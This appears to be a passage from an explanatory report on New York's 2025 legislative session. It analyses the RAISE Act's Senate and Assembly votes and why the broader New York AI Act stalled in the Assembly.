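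The Senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1, the same count as the three bills immediately before it, all on property tax exemptions in Nassau County, so the count isn't strong evidence of enthusiasm. It does show that Senate Republicans did not treat AI safety as a party issue, although they had treated the Dunkirk loan as one. The Assembly's vote is better evidence of support, because members there had just spent an hour and a half hearing the objections.

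The transcript confirms that the June vote was 58 to 1. Accounts of the Senate's January 2026 vote on the amending bill give the same figure.

### Why the New York AI Act failed

Gonzalez's New York AI Act, S1169-A, left the Senate Rules Committee in the same report as the RAISE Act and was 22 places ahead of it on the calendar. It passed the Senate by 50 to 9, also without debate. City & State (2025) described its aims as making AI development more transparent, setting ethical guidelines and combating discrimination in machine learning. In the Assembly, the bill went to the Rules Committee and never reached a floor vote.

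City & State did not explain the difference, and the Assembly's leaders don't seem to have done so in public. One likely reason is the number of organizations each bill would have affected. MultiState contrasted the RAISE Act with the many algorithmic discrimination bills of 2025, which put requirements on any organization that used AI tools. A hospital or bank that used AI to screen job applicants could have had duties under such a bill, while the RAISE Act applied to perhaps ten companies, most of them in California. The New York AI Act would also have required independent audits and let individuals sue, and the final RAISE Act did neither.

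The Senate vote fits this explanation. All nine senators who opposed the New York AI Act were Republicans, and those still in the chamber all voted for the RAISE Act. Borrello, one of the nine, sponsored the RAISE Act. But only nine of 59 votes went against the New York AI Act, and the Assembly had a large Democratic majority, so Republican resistance can't be what stopped that bill there.

Time may have been a larger factor. *As New York legislature adjourns* reported that the session ended in the early hours of Wednesday 18 June with dozens of bills unfinished. The Assembly's leaders therefore had five more days after the Senate's vote, which was enough time to pass the New York AI Act but not to negotiate changes to it. The Senate had finished its session early on Friday 13 June, according to O'Donnell Solutions, and could not be expected to pass an amended version, so the Assembly had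 to accept the Senate's wording or leave the bill for another year. Bores and Gounardes had avoided this problem by making the same final amendments in both houses on the same day.

The Assembly also declined to pass a broad energy bill that week. The Senate had passed a plan to move homes off natural gas, but the Assembly approved only the part that ended a subsidy for new gas connections, known as the 100-foot rule. City & State reported that even this measure led to a long debate and a relatively close vote. Two bills are too few to establish that the Assembly was generally less willing than the Senate to pass broad measures.

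The Assembly voted on the RAISE Act and returned it to the Senate the same day. The Senate did not deliver the bill to Hochul until 9 December, almost six months later.
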